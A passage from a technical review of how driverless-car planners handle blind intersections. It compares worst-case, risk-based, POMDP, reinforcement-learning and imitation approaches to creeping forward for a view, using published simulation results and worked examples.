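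The planner caps the car's speed based on this risk, but the cap never goes below a set minimum, so the car always keeps moving. Park and colleagues ran five scenes 500 times each in the CARLA simulator. In every scene a hidden road user was approaching, and hidden vehicles drove at 1 to 1.5 times the speed limit. The table compares their method with a planner that ignored hidden road users and with a worst-case planner based on reachable sets.

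| Scene | No allowance | Park and colleagues | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% collisions, 14.2 s | 6.0%, 20.6 s | 0%, 31.5 s, froze in 70% of runs |
| 2 | 0.6%, 15.0 s | 0.2%, 16.8 s | 0%, 27.3 s, froze in 0.6% |
| 3 | 8.6%, 8.8 s | 1.4%, 13.0 s | 0%, 21.6 s, never froze |
| 4 | 1.2%, 11.1 s | 0.4%, 17.4 s | 0%, 27.6 s, never froze |
| 5 | 24.0%, 12.6 s | 10.0%, 13.8 s | 0%, 30.3 s, froze in 97.8% |

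In the paper's summary, crossings took 1.48 times as long and collisions fell by a factor of 6.14. Both figures come from scene 3, where the method did best. In scene 1, crossings took 1.45 times as long and collisions fell by a factor of 2.6.

Park and colleagues present the worst-case planner as overcautious, which it was in scenes 1 and 5, but in scenes 3 and 4 it never froze or collided. In scene 3 it took 8.7 seconds longer than their method and avoided the collisions their method still had in 1.4% of crossings. Under the break-even rule, the extra time is worthwhile if designers would accept more than about 620 seconds of delay to avoid one collision. If a hidden vehicle were present in only 39% of crossings, that threshold would rise to about 1,600 seconds, still far below the one million used for real streets. On these numbers, a risk estimate is useful mainly at corners where the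 worst-case planner can't move at all.

### Waiting for a view that could have been fetched

The planners described so far judge the risk from what the ego car can see now. They don't predict that the view will improve if the car moves, so they may wait when they should creep forward.

*Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation*, by Trentin and colleagues, describes software that predicts where visible vehicles might go, as a grid of probabilities, and adds possible hidden vehicles to the same grid. The motion planner treats both alike. In a simulated left turn, the car took 3.8 seconds longer than one with full knowledge because it waited until a stopped vehicle no longer blocked its view. That figure comes from a single run of each version. If the stopped vehicle had been parked, the car might have waited much longer.

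### Planning when part of the situation is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model for choosing a sequence of actions when the decision-maker can't see everything that matters. In 2021, Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues built one for city driving in *Improved Occlusion Scenario Coverage with a POMDP-based Behavior Planner*.

| Part of the POMDP | What it is for the ego car |
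|---|---|
| State | Positions, speeds and routes of the ego car and everyone else, including phantoms |
| Actions | Accelerate at 1.5 m/s², keep the same speed, or brake at 1.5 m/s² |
| Transition model | The probabilities of where everyone will be after the next time step |
| Observations | What the sensors could report about each road user |
| Observation model | The probability of each report in each state |
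| Reward | Penalties for collisions, for driving too slowly or too fast, and for harsh changes of speed |
| Discount factor | 0.95, so each step counts 5% less than the one before |

The planner can't observe the full state, so it uses a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state. A solution to the POMDP is a policy that gives the action with the highest expected total reward for each belief.

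The software builds a tree of simulated drives. It starts from the current belief, picks a possible state at random, tries an action, simulates what happens and what the sensors would report, and then tries another action. After thousands of these drives, it chooses the first action that led to the best results. The car carries out that action, and the software builds a new tree with the latest sensor data. Zhang and colleagues looked 10 seconds ahead in ten steps, with short steps at first and longer ones later, and replanned twice a second.

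### Why simulating the view leads to creeping

Suppose the driverless car is at the American stop sign in traffic of 360 vehicles an hour, where the chance of a hidden conflict is 39%. If a collision counts as one million seconds of delay and one conflict in 100 ends in a collision, each conflict counts as 10,000 seconds of delay on average.

Crossing blind carries an average penalty of 3,900 seconds. If the car waits at the line, its simulated view doesn't change, so the estimated chance of a hidden vehicle stays at 39%. If it creeps forward for about four seconds, its simulated sensors cover the whole relevant stretch of road. The car then lets any vehicle there pass, or crosses if there is none. Creeping adds an average delay of 5.3 seconds, plus a penalty for the risk that the car's nose is hit while it sticks out into the lane. Creeping is therefore much better than crossing blind unless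 the nose is very likely to be hit.

The designers don't need to reward the car for looking, because the tree includes the car's next decision, and seeing more is valuable because it changes that decision. As with the break-even rule, the planner must look far enough ahead to reach the moment when the view opens.

A popular shortcut, called QMDP, loses this advantage. It first works out how good each action would be if the car could see everything, and then averages over the belief:

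Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) × Q_MDP(s, a)

b(s) is the probability of state s, and Q_MDP(s, a) is the value of taking action a in that state and then acting with full knowledge for the rest of the drive. The formula is quick to compute because it leaves out the observations, but this amounts to assuming that all uncertainty disappears after one step, whatever the car does.

At the stop sign, QMDP still avoids dashing out blind, because that carries an average penalty of 3,900 seconds. It puts the penalty for waiting one second at only about three seconds, one for the step and about two for a gap, because it assumes the car will know everything a second later. It gives creeping no credit for the better view, because it assumes the car would learn just as much by staying put. A second later the car has learned nothing, so it waits again. It may still roll forward if the reward favours progress, but it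 has no reason to move to a place where it can see.

### Phantoms that may not exist

A POMDP planner also needs a probability that a hidden vehicle exists. If every drive it simulates includes a hidden vehicle at top speed, it is again planning for the worst case and can freeze.

In *A POMDP maneuver planner for occlusions in urban scenarios*, Hubmann, Quetschlich and colleagues (2019) gave each phantom, or possible hidden vehicle, a probability of existing based on traffic density. They also predicted the car's view throughout the planning period, accounting for buildings and moving vehicles that block it. Each phantom represents the full set of positions a hidden vehicle could reach, so one simulated drive covers many possible positions. In simulated intersections, the car approached hidden areas much less cautiously than one whose planner used only the current view, and drove almost the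 same way as a car that knew where everyone was. That similarity can't hold at every corner, because at a blind American stop sign a car that relies on its own sensors has to creep forward, while one that knew where everyone was would not.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea so that when the driverless car's view grows by u metres in a simulated step, the chance that a phantom appears rises by u/L, where L is the length of lane that contains one vehicle on average. With 180 vehicles an hour coming from the left at 30 mph, L is about 270 metres. A creep that extends the view in that direction from 15 to 45 metres then has an 11% chance of revealing a vehicle. If no phantom appears, the simulation moves its possible position back to the new edge of the view and the car continues.

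The part of the probability that depends on the car's view growing is zero while the car is stationary, even though vehicles keep arriving. A second part, based on location, has to make up for that. It is higher near a crosswalk, for example, than on an ordinary stretch of road.

Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of the planner in a simulator. One used these probabilities, one had full knowledge, and in the third, phantoms always appeared at top speed.

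| Scene | Planner with probabilities | Worst-case planner |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk behind a parked vehicle, two pedestrians | Crept forward, stopped for them, then drove on | Never got going again |
| Bus stop, one pedestrian crossing in front of the bus | Avoided the pedestrian and drove on slowly | Never got going again |
| Left turn, with a moving truck hiding another vehicle | Crept for about three seconds, let the vehicle pass, then turned | Turned, but more cautiously |

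The worst-case planner deadlocked at the crosswalk and the bus stop but not at the intersection, where the truck moved out of the way. The experiment shows that probabilities can break a deadlock, but it doesn't include a blind intersection with a fixed obstruction. Zhang and colleagues show one speed profile per planner in each scene and give no collision rates.

Wray, Lange and colleagues also applied the method to blocked views in *POMDPs for safe visibility reasoning in autonomous vehicles* (2021), which *What's Hidden Matters* (2026) lists beside Hubmann's planner. Some designers split the problem up to make it easier to solve. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes MODIA, a framework that uses a separate small POMDP for each road user at an intersection. Each POMDP outputs a recommended action, and a separate module chooses what the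 car does.

### Rare events and computing time

Nyberg and colleagues object that POMDP solvers that plan while the car is driving rely on simulated drives, which are a poor way to find rare dangers. They add that these solvers have trouble producing smooth motion.

Suppose a planner simulates 2,000 drives before each decision, and one real crossing in 10,000 would end in a collision because a hidden driver is speeding and looking at a phone. There is an 82% chance that none of the simulated drives includes that driver, in which case the planner's average leaves out the risk. If a collision counts as one million seconds of delay, that risk is equivalent to 100 seconds, far more than the four seconds spent creeping forward.

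Representing a phantom vehicle as a reachable set, meaning every position it could reach, lets one simulated drive cover speeding drivers along with everyone else. But this also overstates the danger, so the planner becomes more cautious, somewhat like a worst-case planner. Designers can instead simulate dangerous cases more often than they occur and give them less weight, but they have to know which cases are dangerous. Zhang and Fisac accept that POMDP planners are less cautious than worst-case planners, but point out that the POMDP approach doesn't guarantee safety.

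Computing time limits how many drives the planner can simulate. With three actions and only two possible observations at each step, such as "a vehicle appears" and "nothing appears", a ten-step tree has about 60 million branches. Müller, Strohbeck and colleagues (2021) point out in *Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors* that solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete in general, so the work can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. Planners that run in a car therefore explore only the promising branches and accept an approximate answer. Others calculate a policy for every situation in advance, but their software must already know the roads and rules.

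### Who sets the limit?

Each of these planners uses a number to set how much danger the car will accept to save a second. In McGill and colleagues' model, it is the limit of 0.02. In a POMDP, it is part of the reward, where few people outside the design team are likely to look for it.

Zhang and colleagues' reward subtracts 100,000 points for hitting a real road user, 10,000 for hitting a phantom, and 200 in each time step for every metre per second below the desired speed. If the desired speed is 8 metres per second, standing still loses 1,600 points a step. Hitting a phantom loses as many points as about six steps of standing still, and hitting a real road user as many as about 62. The shortest steps last half a second, so a real collision can count for as little as 31 seconds of delay. The weights came from testing values in simulation to see which produced good driving. They may suit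 a simulator in which somebody is always about to appear, but it would be reckless to use them as a measure of how much a crash matters.

Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*, show that the reward directly affects how the car balances speed and safety. They simulated a T-junction with a clear view and about 720 vehicles an hour. When they raised the penalty for each action the car took, it crossed sooner but collided more often. They also compared a cautious version of their POMDP planner with a simple rule of going when the nearest vehicle was at least 4.5 seconds away. On right turns, the car had no collisions in 1,000 simulations with either method, and it was quicker with the planner. On left turns, it collided in 0.2% of simulations with the planner and in none with the rule.

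A stated limit lets outsiders ask whether it is reasonable, but the answer depends on what the limit measures. McGill and colleagues' limit of 0.02 applies to incidents, most of which aren't crashes. If crossing traffic produces one collision for every 2,040 conflicts, as 1985 research found, 0.02 incidents means about one collision in 100,000 crossings. That is close to the higher of the two estimates for left turns in Torrance, about one in 150,000. But the ratio may not hold at a blind corner, and the model cars collided far more often than this estimate implies.

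If the planner recalculates the risk ten times a second, a car that waits for 20 seconds gets 200 chances to go, and it goes the first time the estimate falls below the limit. If sensor noise makes the estimate fluctuate, the car will tend to leave when the estimate is too low, so the actual risk is higher than the stated limit. Requiring the estimate to stay below the limit for half a second or so would reduce the effect.

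### Combining the guarantee with the odds

Designers can combine worst-case sets with probabilities. Müller and colleagues start from the set of states in which the car always has some safe way to continue. For each of several hundred plans, their software estimates the probability that the car will leave that set, accounting for how reliable the road information is. It then picks the plan with the best combination of low risk and passenger comfort. A plan with zero risk has the same formal guarantee as a worst-case plan, while the guarantee for any other plan holds only with the calculated probability.

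The planner was tested on a real car at a junction near Ulm in Germany, where a house hides the road that the car must join. Roadside sensors showed the car what was behind the house. The test therefore provides little evidence about a car that has to creep to see, but the risk measure doesn't depend on where the information comes from. At the American stop sign, no plan that enters the lane has zero risk, so the car would go only if the designers let comfort and progress outweigh a small risk.

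Newer work keeps a strict fallback and uses the expected future to choose among the plans that have one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, plan an exploratory path and a fallback path at the same time. They limit the car's speed using the reachable sets of phantom vehicles, and they tested the method in simulation and at real blind intersections. Nyberg and colleagues' 2026 planner bases its main plan on a single most likely future. They propose weighing several futures by learned probabilities instead, while keeping the fallback for the worst one.

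This should make the approach smoother at most corners, but it wouldn't let the car proceed from the American stop sign, where it has no safe fallback however it enters.

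## Can a car learn when to creep?

Engineers have to write down how traffic behaves for a POMDP planner. Reinforcement learning replaces much of that work with trial and error. Software drives many thousands of simulated trips, gains points for good outcomes and loses them for bad ones, and gradually favours the actions that led to higher totals. Engineers don't have to write a rule for creeping, but they still have to choose how many points each outcome gains or loses.

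### The first direct test

Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a learner would discover creeping. They used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the points a car can expect if it takes action a in situation s and chooses well afterwards. After each simulated step, training moves the estimate towards

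r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the points from that step, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is the discount factor. As with a POMDP planner, creeping can get a high estimate even if it earns no points itself, because it gives the car a better view for its next choice.

They gave the car three different sets of actions:

- **Wait or go.** Once the car goes, it drives all the way through.
- **Speed up, slow down or hold.** The car can change its speed at any point along its path.
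- **Wait, creep or go.** The car can also move forward slowly before it commits itself.

With a clear view, the car only needed to choose when to go. The wait-or-go policy finished 28% faster on average than a time-to-collision rule, which goes only when every approaching vehicle is at least a set number of seconds away. Across the four simpler intersections, it had 7 collisions in 40,000 runs. It also learned to pull out close behind a passing car, which Isele and colleagues found useful in dense traffic but different from how they drive themselves.

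In the blind test, the car turned left across two lanes, with obstructions 30, 60 or 90 metres long on the left, the right or both sides. Other vehicles drove at up to 45 mph and never braked for the car. Each second, there was a 40% chance that a new vehicle would appear. A run ended after 60 seconds if the car had not got across.

Each cell in the table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, the share that ran out of time, and the average time of the successful runs.

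| Length of obstruction | Time-to-collision rule with creeping | Learned: wait or go | Learned: wait, creep or go | Learned: speed up, slow down or hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0%, 15.9%, 28.6 s | 29.2%, 0.1%, 12.0 s | 7.1%, 0.1%, 11.7 s | 7.3%, 0.1%, 9.6 s |
| 60 m | 0%, 16.9%, 28.9 s | 36.7%, 6.2%, 21.3 s | 7.1%, 0%, 16.0 s | 11.1%, 0.1%, 9.9 s |
| 90 m | 0%, 12.4%, 28.7 s | 27.9%, 45.8%, 30.8 s | 3.7%, 0%, 16.0 s | 13.8%, 0%, 10.3 s |

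Adding a creep action to the choice between waiting and going cut collisions by a factor of four to eight. The policy with full control of its speed also learned to move forward for a better view, and it was the fastest. But it collided more often behind the longer obstructions, probably because it had more to learn.

The car never collided when it followed the rule with creeping, but it was slow. Heavy traffic probably explains much of the delay. If the 40% chance covers both lanes, Adams' formula gives an average wait of 19 seconds for a six-second gap, even with a clear view.

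### What a collision cost the learner

The car gained 1 point for getting across, lost 10 for a collision and lost 0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. The collision penalty therefore equals 1,000 steps, or 200 seconds of delay. That makes K in the break-even rule 200, one five-thousandth of the value used there for real streets. With K at 200, one more collision in every 100 runs is worth accepting if it saves more than two seconds a run.

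If each timeout counts as 60 seconds, the rule with creeping took 17 to 22 seconds longer per run than the learned creep policy but had 3.7 to 7.1 fewer collisions per 100 runs. The rule is therefore the better choice for anyone who would accept more than about 450 seconds of total delay for each collision avoided. The learned policy scores higher on the experiment's own points system. With the 60-metre obstruction, it averages about −0.6 points a run, against about −0.9 for the rule. So some of its collisions result from the way points are awarded, and better training alone would not necessarily remove them.

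The points also help explain the wait-or-go policy, which collided in 28 to 37% of runs. A car that waits until time runs out loses 3 points. A car that goes without a clear view, with a collision chance of p, can expect 1 − 11p points, ignoring the seconds the turn takes and any discount on later points. Going is therefore better whenever p is below 4/11, or 36%. Without the time limit, a car stuck for more than 200 seconds would lose more points than it would in a crash.

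Isele and colleagues note that it is hard to shape rewards so that a learner reaches zero collisions. Raising the collision penalty means the learner must detect smaller differences in risk. If the penalty equals one million seconds of delay, saving ten seconds justifies an added collision risk of only one in 100,000. A learner would need millions of simulated runs to measure differences that small, and Isele and colleagues trained their clear-view policies on 250,000 to one million runs.

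### Moving to a different intersection

A policy that creeps well at one corner may do badly at another. Isele and colleagues tested wait-or-go policies at intersections they weren't trained on, and none did well everywhere. These tests covered only intersections with a clear view. The policy trained on a left turn into a one-lane road succeeded in 97% of straight crossings of a similar road, but in only 76% of left turns across two lanes and 61% of crossings of a busy six-lane road.

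They suspect the cause is largely how the car represents the street. Their network received a grid seen from above, with each cell marked as occupied, empty or hidden. *Learning Occlusion-aware Decision-making from Agent Interaction via Active Perception* (Jia, Shu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the grid with lines that trace the edge of the visible area, the lanes and the recent paths of visible vehicles. Putting the grid back into the paper's system, Pad-AI, reduced its success rate at a blind crossroads by 31%.

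Pad-AI also chooses larger actions, which are three-second manoeuvres such as easing forward or giving way. The car carries out the first second of each before it chooses again. The system learned poorly with steps of a tenth of a second and reacted too late with two-second steps. In training, hidden vehicles came out at varied times and speeds. More of them started near the edge of the car's view early in training, so that the car met them often.

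Jia and colleagues compared Pad-AI with three planners in the CARLA simulator, with 100 runs per scene. The table gives successes, collisions and the average speed of the successful runs.

| Planner | Blind T-junction | Blind crossroads |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden vehicles | 54%, 46%, 12.1 m/s | 23%, 77%, 11.7 m/s |
| Koschi and Althoff's worst-case sets | 23%, 0%, 5.9 m/s | 12%, 0%, 5.1 m/s |
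| Zhang and Fisac's pursuit game | 100%, 0%, 8.8 m/s | 67%, 33%, 10.5 m/s |
| Pad-AI | 100%, 0%, 9.3 m/s | 100%, 0%, 7.1 m/s |

The pursuit game's proof covers one hidden pursuer at a time, and vehicles could come out from both sides at the crossroads, so its collisions there don't contradict the proof. Pad-AI had no collisions in 100 runs, but that is too few to rule out a crash rate of 3%.

The car was also moving at 7 to 9 metres per second, so it was rolling through rather than inching out from a stop line, and its view probably opened up much earlier than at the American stop sign. Here the car learned to slow down in time to look. Jia and colleagues have left tests on real roads for future work.

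### Putting a filter around the policy

Pad-AI has a safety check between the policy and the car. A second network predicts where visible vehicles will go, and the car drops a manoeuvre that would bring it too close to any of them. During training, the policy gained points for completing a manoeuvre, lost points for a collision and got none for a dropped manoeuvre. Without the check, the success rate in a separate overtaking test fell by 23%.

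This check works only on vehicles that the sensors have already detected, so it can't prevent a blind dash. The policy has to make the car cautious before any vehicle is detected. A filter based on reachable sets would also cover hidden vehicles, but at the American stop sign it would block every entry, however well the policy had learned to creep.

Wang and colleagues' probability limit is a compromise that designers can use to constrain a learned policy. The tolerated risk then determines how far the car may creep, and the policy controls how it drives within that limit.

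Wang and colleagues also doubt that a policy can learn this caution from sensor data, because a network learns to connect a dangerous object with a safe action, and a hidden object isn't in the data. *Pictura* (2026) provides evidence against that view. Its policy, Alberti, learned through simulated cameras by self-play, in which copies of the policy drove among one another. At a blind corner with a hidden oncoming car, Alberti stopped, then moved forward cautiously until the car came into view. A second policy, which was given everyone's position, accelerated through ahead of the car.

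At similar corners with no hidden car, Alberti was just as cautious, which is right for a car that can't tell the two cases apart. The corner itself is visible, and a policy can learn through self-play that vehicles sometimes come round it.

Self-play doesn't produce every behaviour that a public road requires. The project behind *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) aims to put its policy on the streets of Tartu, Estonia, but the team has no general way to determine whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line, so it can't easily reward yielding. Rewarding a proper creep directly would probably be at least as hard.

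### Copying drivers

Many end-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path, learn by imitating recorded human driving or a simulated expert. Human recordings include creeping, but they rarely show what it is for. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (Jia, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that encounters with hidden road users are scarce in real driving, which limits what a model can learn by imitation.

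They therefore generated artificial encounters in which a simulated hidden vehicle heads for a conflict with the driverless car. They trained a network on these to predict the risk along each lane, and an ordinary planner added a penalty equal to that risk times the square of the car's speed. On recorded Waymo traffic, the shortest time to collision was 78% longer with this method than with an earlier one that also allowed for hidden road users.

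Imitation has a further problem when the teacher sees more than the student. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a maze. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. The student can see only a few squares around itself and needs to explore, but the teacher never explores, so the student never learns to. According to *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), such a student instead learns the teacher's behaviour averaged over everything the student can't see.

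Suppose a simulated expert at the American stop sign can see through the parked cars. In traffic of 360 vehicles an hour, it goes at once 61% of the time and waits 39% of the time, when a hidden vehicle is too close. A student trained to imitate the expert sees only the same parked cars each time, so it learns to go at random 61% of the time. Each time it goes, there is still a 39% chance that a hidden vehicle is too close. The student never learns to creep, because the expert could already see the traffic and never needed to creep.

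Experts used in driving simulators can detect road users that the student's cameras can't see. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) removed those road users from the expert's information and made the expert more cautious about what it could see. The student's score on a set of long simulated routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1, though the test doesn't show how much each change contributed. Removing the hidden vehicles keeps the student from copying reactions to things it can't see, but it doesn't teach creeping, because an expert that doesn't know about hidden vehicles still has no reason to look for them.

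Recordings of human drivers avoid the extreme case of a demonstrator who can see through parked cars. But a driver may still act on information the model never receives, such as a glimpse through a car window or the sound of an engine. The model can then learn to stop, roll forward and go without learning that the decision to go depends on what has come into view.

Grislain and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a reinforcement-learning penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. With the narrowest field of view, the share of time steps spent in collision fell from 5.7% to 3.7%, but the share of drives with any collision barely changed, from 25.2% to 24.7%.

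### End-to-end models meet hidden traffic

Tests from 2026 show that learned driving models are far from creeping well, though none makes a car edge past a stop line to get a view. *OnCue* (Ma, Song et al., 2026) inserts hidden vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians into recorded Waymo traffic and controls how long each is visible before a possible collision. In the hardest tests, a search of more than 1,300 manoeuvres found no way to avoid the hazard once it had appeared, so the car had to slow down beforehand.

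In 31 such tests with hidden vehicles, a learned planner called LatentDriver collided 90% of the time. A simple rule collided 16% of the time when it included hypothetical hidden hazards and every time when it didn't. LatentDriver did no better when the researchers made the obstructions transparent, probably because its input leaves out some visible road users, so failing to anticipate hidden vehicles doesn't fully explain its collisions.

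A collision count can also mislead. In 29 situations with a cyclist, LatentDriver avoided a collision when the cyclist was visible for one second but collided when the cyclist was visible for three. It typically didn't brake at all in the three-second cases, so it had probably avoided collisions in the one-second cases by getting past the cyclist first.

Ma and colleagues then trained LatentDriver further and tested it on 484 cases in which the car could still avoid the hazard after it appeared.

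| Further training | Collisions with the hidden road user | Distance covered in 8 s with no hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 103 m |
| Recorded driving only | 78% | 71 m |
| Recorded driving plus demonstrations of safe manoeuvres | 24% | 58 m |

Training on more recorded driving made the planner slower but no safer around hidden road users. The demonstrations helped a great deal, but the car made less progress and came into contact with other road users in 4.6% of tests, compared with 0.4% after training on recorded driving alone.

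Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, inserted stop signs into reconstructed street scenes and trained two driving models on an expert's responses. Both models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, are built on networks that process images and text. After training, AutoVLA planned to stop before the line in 90% of cases, up from 10%, and ReCogDrive in 67%, up from 0%. AutoVLA's rate of yielding rose from 46% to 98%, but ReCogDrive's stayed at 59%.

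The same study shows that copying good plans isn't enough. After AutoVLA was trained to copy an expert's responses to pedestrians stepping out from behind a vehicle, 58% of its plans for fixed moments were collision-free, up from 26%. But when the model drove the simulated car itself, it hit the pedestrian in 75% of runs, up from 36% before the training. Two more rounds of training, in which the model's own driving determined what it saw next, brought this down to 12%.

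Models can also plan to travel further when a hazard is hidden. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) covered a hazard in the camera image and compared the planned distance with the distance when another part of the image was covered. With the hazard covered, AutoVLA planned to travel 0.66 metres further and a second model 0.17 metres further, but a third planned to travel 1.12 metres less. Covering part of an image is different from a van blocking the view at a corner, but a model that speeds up when it loses sight of something is unlikely to creep. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) found a related fault in a planner that stopped accounting for a road user as soon as another vehicle hid it.

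Common simulation tests may miss these faults. A simulated scene built from one car's recordings leaves out the vehicles hidden from that car. *DriveE2E* (2025) reconstructed intersections from roadside sensors, and three of four models scored higher when the researchers removed the road users that the car couldn't see. One model's driving score rose from 62.3 to 65.9.

### Which hidden road users matter?

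Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, might help a car decide where it needs to look. *What's Hidden Matters*, a July 2026 paper co-written by Isele, trained such models to describe the hidden road user that matters most to the car's plan.

To find these road users, the researchers ran a planner with and without information about each hidden one and measured how much the planned path changed. If the path stays the same, the car doesn't need to look. They kept 1,250 short scenes in which the difference was large. GPT-5 was given each hidden road user's type and position, and it labeled the visual clue, the object blocking the view, the urgency and the direction. Clues included a partly visible vehicle, a glow of headlights and the reactions of other drivers.

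Before this training, the best model agreed with the labels 44% of the time on average, and afterwards the best reached 59%. A small 3-billion-parameter model reached 48% after training, more than a model 24 times its size that hadn't had the training. One model scored 54% after training on scenes chosen by their effect on the plan, and 41% after training on randomly chosen hidden road users. Direction is the hardest part for a creeping car, and even the best model chose the right one of eight sectors only about half the time.

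Every training scene contained a hidden road user, so the models had no examples of an empty blind spot. At a blind intersection, the car mostly needs to detect whether anyone is there, and a vehicle completely hidden behind a parked van may leave no clue in the image.

The models took between 47 and 323 milliseconds per answer, fast enough to run alongside a planner a few times a second. The researchers suggest converting the urgency and direction into costs that a planner can use. They have not yet tested whether a car drives more safely with this advice.

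## Will hidden drivers see the creeping car and slow down?

Drivers on the cross street can often see the ego car before it can see them, because its nose comes out ahead of its sensor. If they notice the nose and slow down, the ego car could get across at corners where worst-case planning would keep it at the line forever.

The triangles that give the ego car's visible distance also give the distance from which another driver can see its nose:

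V_other = a(1 + b/x)

Here x is the distance from the car's nose forward to the corner, and a and b are the same as in the visible-distance formula. On roads 5 metres wide, a and b are both 2.5 metres.

| Nose short of the corner | Another driver can see the nose from | The ego car's sensor covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 8.8 m | 4.6 m |
| 0.5 m | 15 m | 5.0 m |
| 0.1 m | 65 m | 5.5 m |
| 0 m | anywhere on a straight street | 5.6 m |

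A driver with a line of sight to the creeping car's nose may still not notice it. When the nose is level with the wall, a driver 30 metres away sees the front of the car almost edge-on, so its 1.7-metre width looks like about 14 centimetres. When the nose is half a metre further out, the visible part looks about 60 centimetres wide.

### Creeping to look and creeping to ask for room

A car that creeps forward to see better still yields to any traffic that comes into view, and it can check for that traffic even if no other driver notices it. Creeping forward to get other drivers to slow down can work at corners where the car would have to move too far out before it could see, but it fails if the other driver is looking at a phone.

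A car creeping forward to see should go no further than the view requires, but to get another driver to slow down, it has to be conspicuous and move early and steadily enough for that driver to understand what it is doing.

Drivers at crosswalks often inch forward to show pedestrians what they intend, according to Toyota's *How vehicles talk to pedestrians*. A driverless car can get this wrong. Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist* describes a Google car that crept into a four-way stop to claim its turn, but so slightly that the other driver didn't notice.

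That other driver also had to stop, whereas a hidden driver on a street with priority is moving at full speed and has no reason to expect a request to yield. A small movement will probably have even less effect on the hidden driver.

### What drivers did at four blind junctions

*Deadlock-Free Planner for Occluded Intersections Using Estimated Visibility of Hidden Vehicles* is the fullest attempt to base a planner on other drivers' reactions. Narksri and colleagues first recorded how people drive at blind corners, having 18 drivers take a Toyota Prius with a roof lidar through four junctions without traffic lights in a residential part of Nagoya, for 232 crossings in total. Five of the drivers were driving-school instructors, four were 65 or older, and nine were neither.

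Most drivers approached at about 8 metres per second, just under the 30 km/h limit, and most slowed down before the junction. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar speed curves, sorted the crossings into three kinds:

- **Cruising.** The driver kept a roughly constant speed through the junction.
- **Slowing.** The driver eased off and then went through.
- **Yielding.** The driver slowed much more. In the model, this becomes a full stop.

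Narksri and colleagues then proposed that a hidden driver cruises until the ego car comes into view, and afterwards either yields or slows. The recordings support the three behaviours but not the switch from cruising to yielding or slowing, because the speed curves don't show whether another car had appeared. At two of the four junctions, drivers were also in the ego car's position and slowed because road markings required them to stop.

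The model is cautious in one respect, because its hidden drivers never slow until they have seen the ego car, while many of the recorded drivers slowed for the corner itself.

### How the planner uses these reactions

The planner represents hidden traffic with a particle filter, which tracks many imagined vehicles at once. Every 0.1 seconds, the filter keeps those that fit the sensor data.

1. It moves every imagined vehicle along the cross street. Each has a position, a speed, an acceleration and a yes-or-no marker for whether its driver has noticed the ego car.
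2. It switches the marker to yes once the ego car's nose has been visible to that driver for 2.3 seconds.
3. It has a driver who has noticed brake to a stop if 1.5 metres per second squared is enough. Otherwise the driver slows at 0.8 metres per second squared and goes through first. Everyone else continues at 8.3 metres per second.
4. It gives a low weight to any vehicle in a stretch that the sensors report as empty, and redraws the set according to the weights.
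5. It sends the ego car across if the car can clear the conflict zone before the earliest remaining vehicle arrives.

At 8.3 metres per second, a driver covers 19 metres before reacting and another 23 while stopping. So drivers at least 42 metres away when the creeping car's nose appears will yield, and closer ones will pass in front. The last driver who doesn't yield reaches the junction five to six seconds after the nose appears, and the model then treats the way as clear.

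The driver-attention setting in McGill and colleagues' risk model allows for reactions more gradually than this all-or-nothing rule.

### The simulated crossings

In the simulations, the driverless car started 50 metres from the junction at 8.3 metres per second, and each run ended after 20 seconds. The comparison planner followed the phantom-vehicle rule.

On 5 metre roads, both planners stopped the car with its nose at the edge. The comparison planner kept it there until time ran out. With the new planner, the car waited a few seconds while the imagined drivers began to yield, then drove across. On 15 metre roads, the two planners produced identical speeds, because the car could see far enough on the approach without relying on other drivers to yield.

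Narksri and colleagues also tested imperfect perception, assuming that the software correctly classified stretches of road as visible or hidden only 70% of the time. On the narrow roads, the car waited slightly longer before crossing, and on the wide ones it slowed down more and set off later.

These runs show that the assumption breaks the deadlock, but not that crossing was safe, because the only cross traffic described is the imagined vehicles, which always react as the model specifies.

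A real driver might not notice the creeping car or slow down. Suppose one is 15 metres away, doing 30 km/h and looking elsewhere, when the driverless car sets off from the edge of a 5 metre road, accelerating at the planner's 3 metres per second squared. Its sensor detects the other car 0.8 seconds later. If the driverless car then brakes at the planner's normal rate, its nose stops 1.9 metres past the edge, about 25 centimetres into the other car's path. Emergency braking would stop it 30 centimetres short of that path.

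If the driverless car instead crept forward at one metre per second, it would detect the same driver when its nose was 0.85 metres out and could stop 60 centimetres short of the other car's path. Unlike the planner's approach of waiting and then accelerating, creeping protects against a driver who doesn't react.

Narksri's earlier planner, described in the thesis, did creep. It kept the car at the line until hidden drivers had been able to see its nose for 1.2 seconds, then let it move up to 6 metres past the line, which at the planner's settings means a top speed of about 1.4 metres per second. Narksri simulated the planner with lidar recordings from the two Nagoya junctions with mandatory stops, and compared it with an instructor who drove through each eight times. The simulated car and the instructor both paused, edged out and then accelerated. When the planner did not assume that hidden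 drivers could see the nose, the simulated car never left the line.

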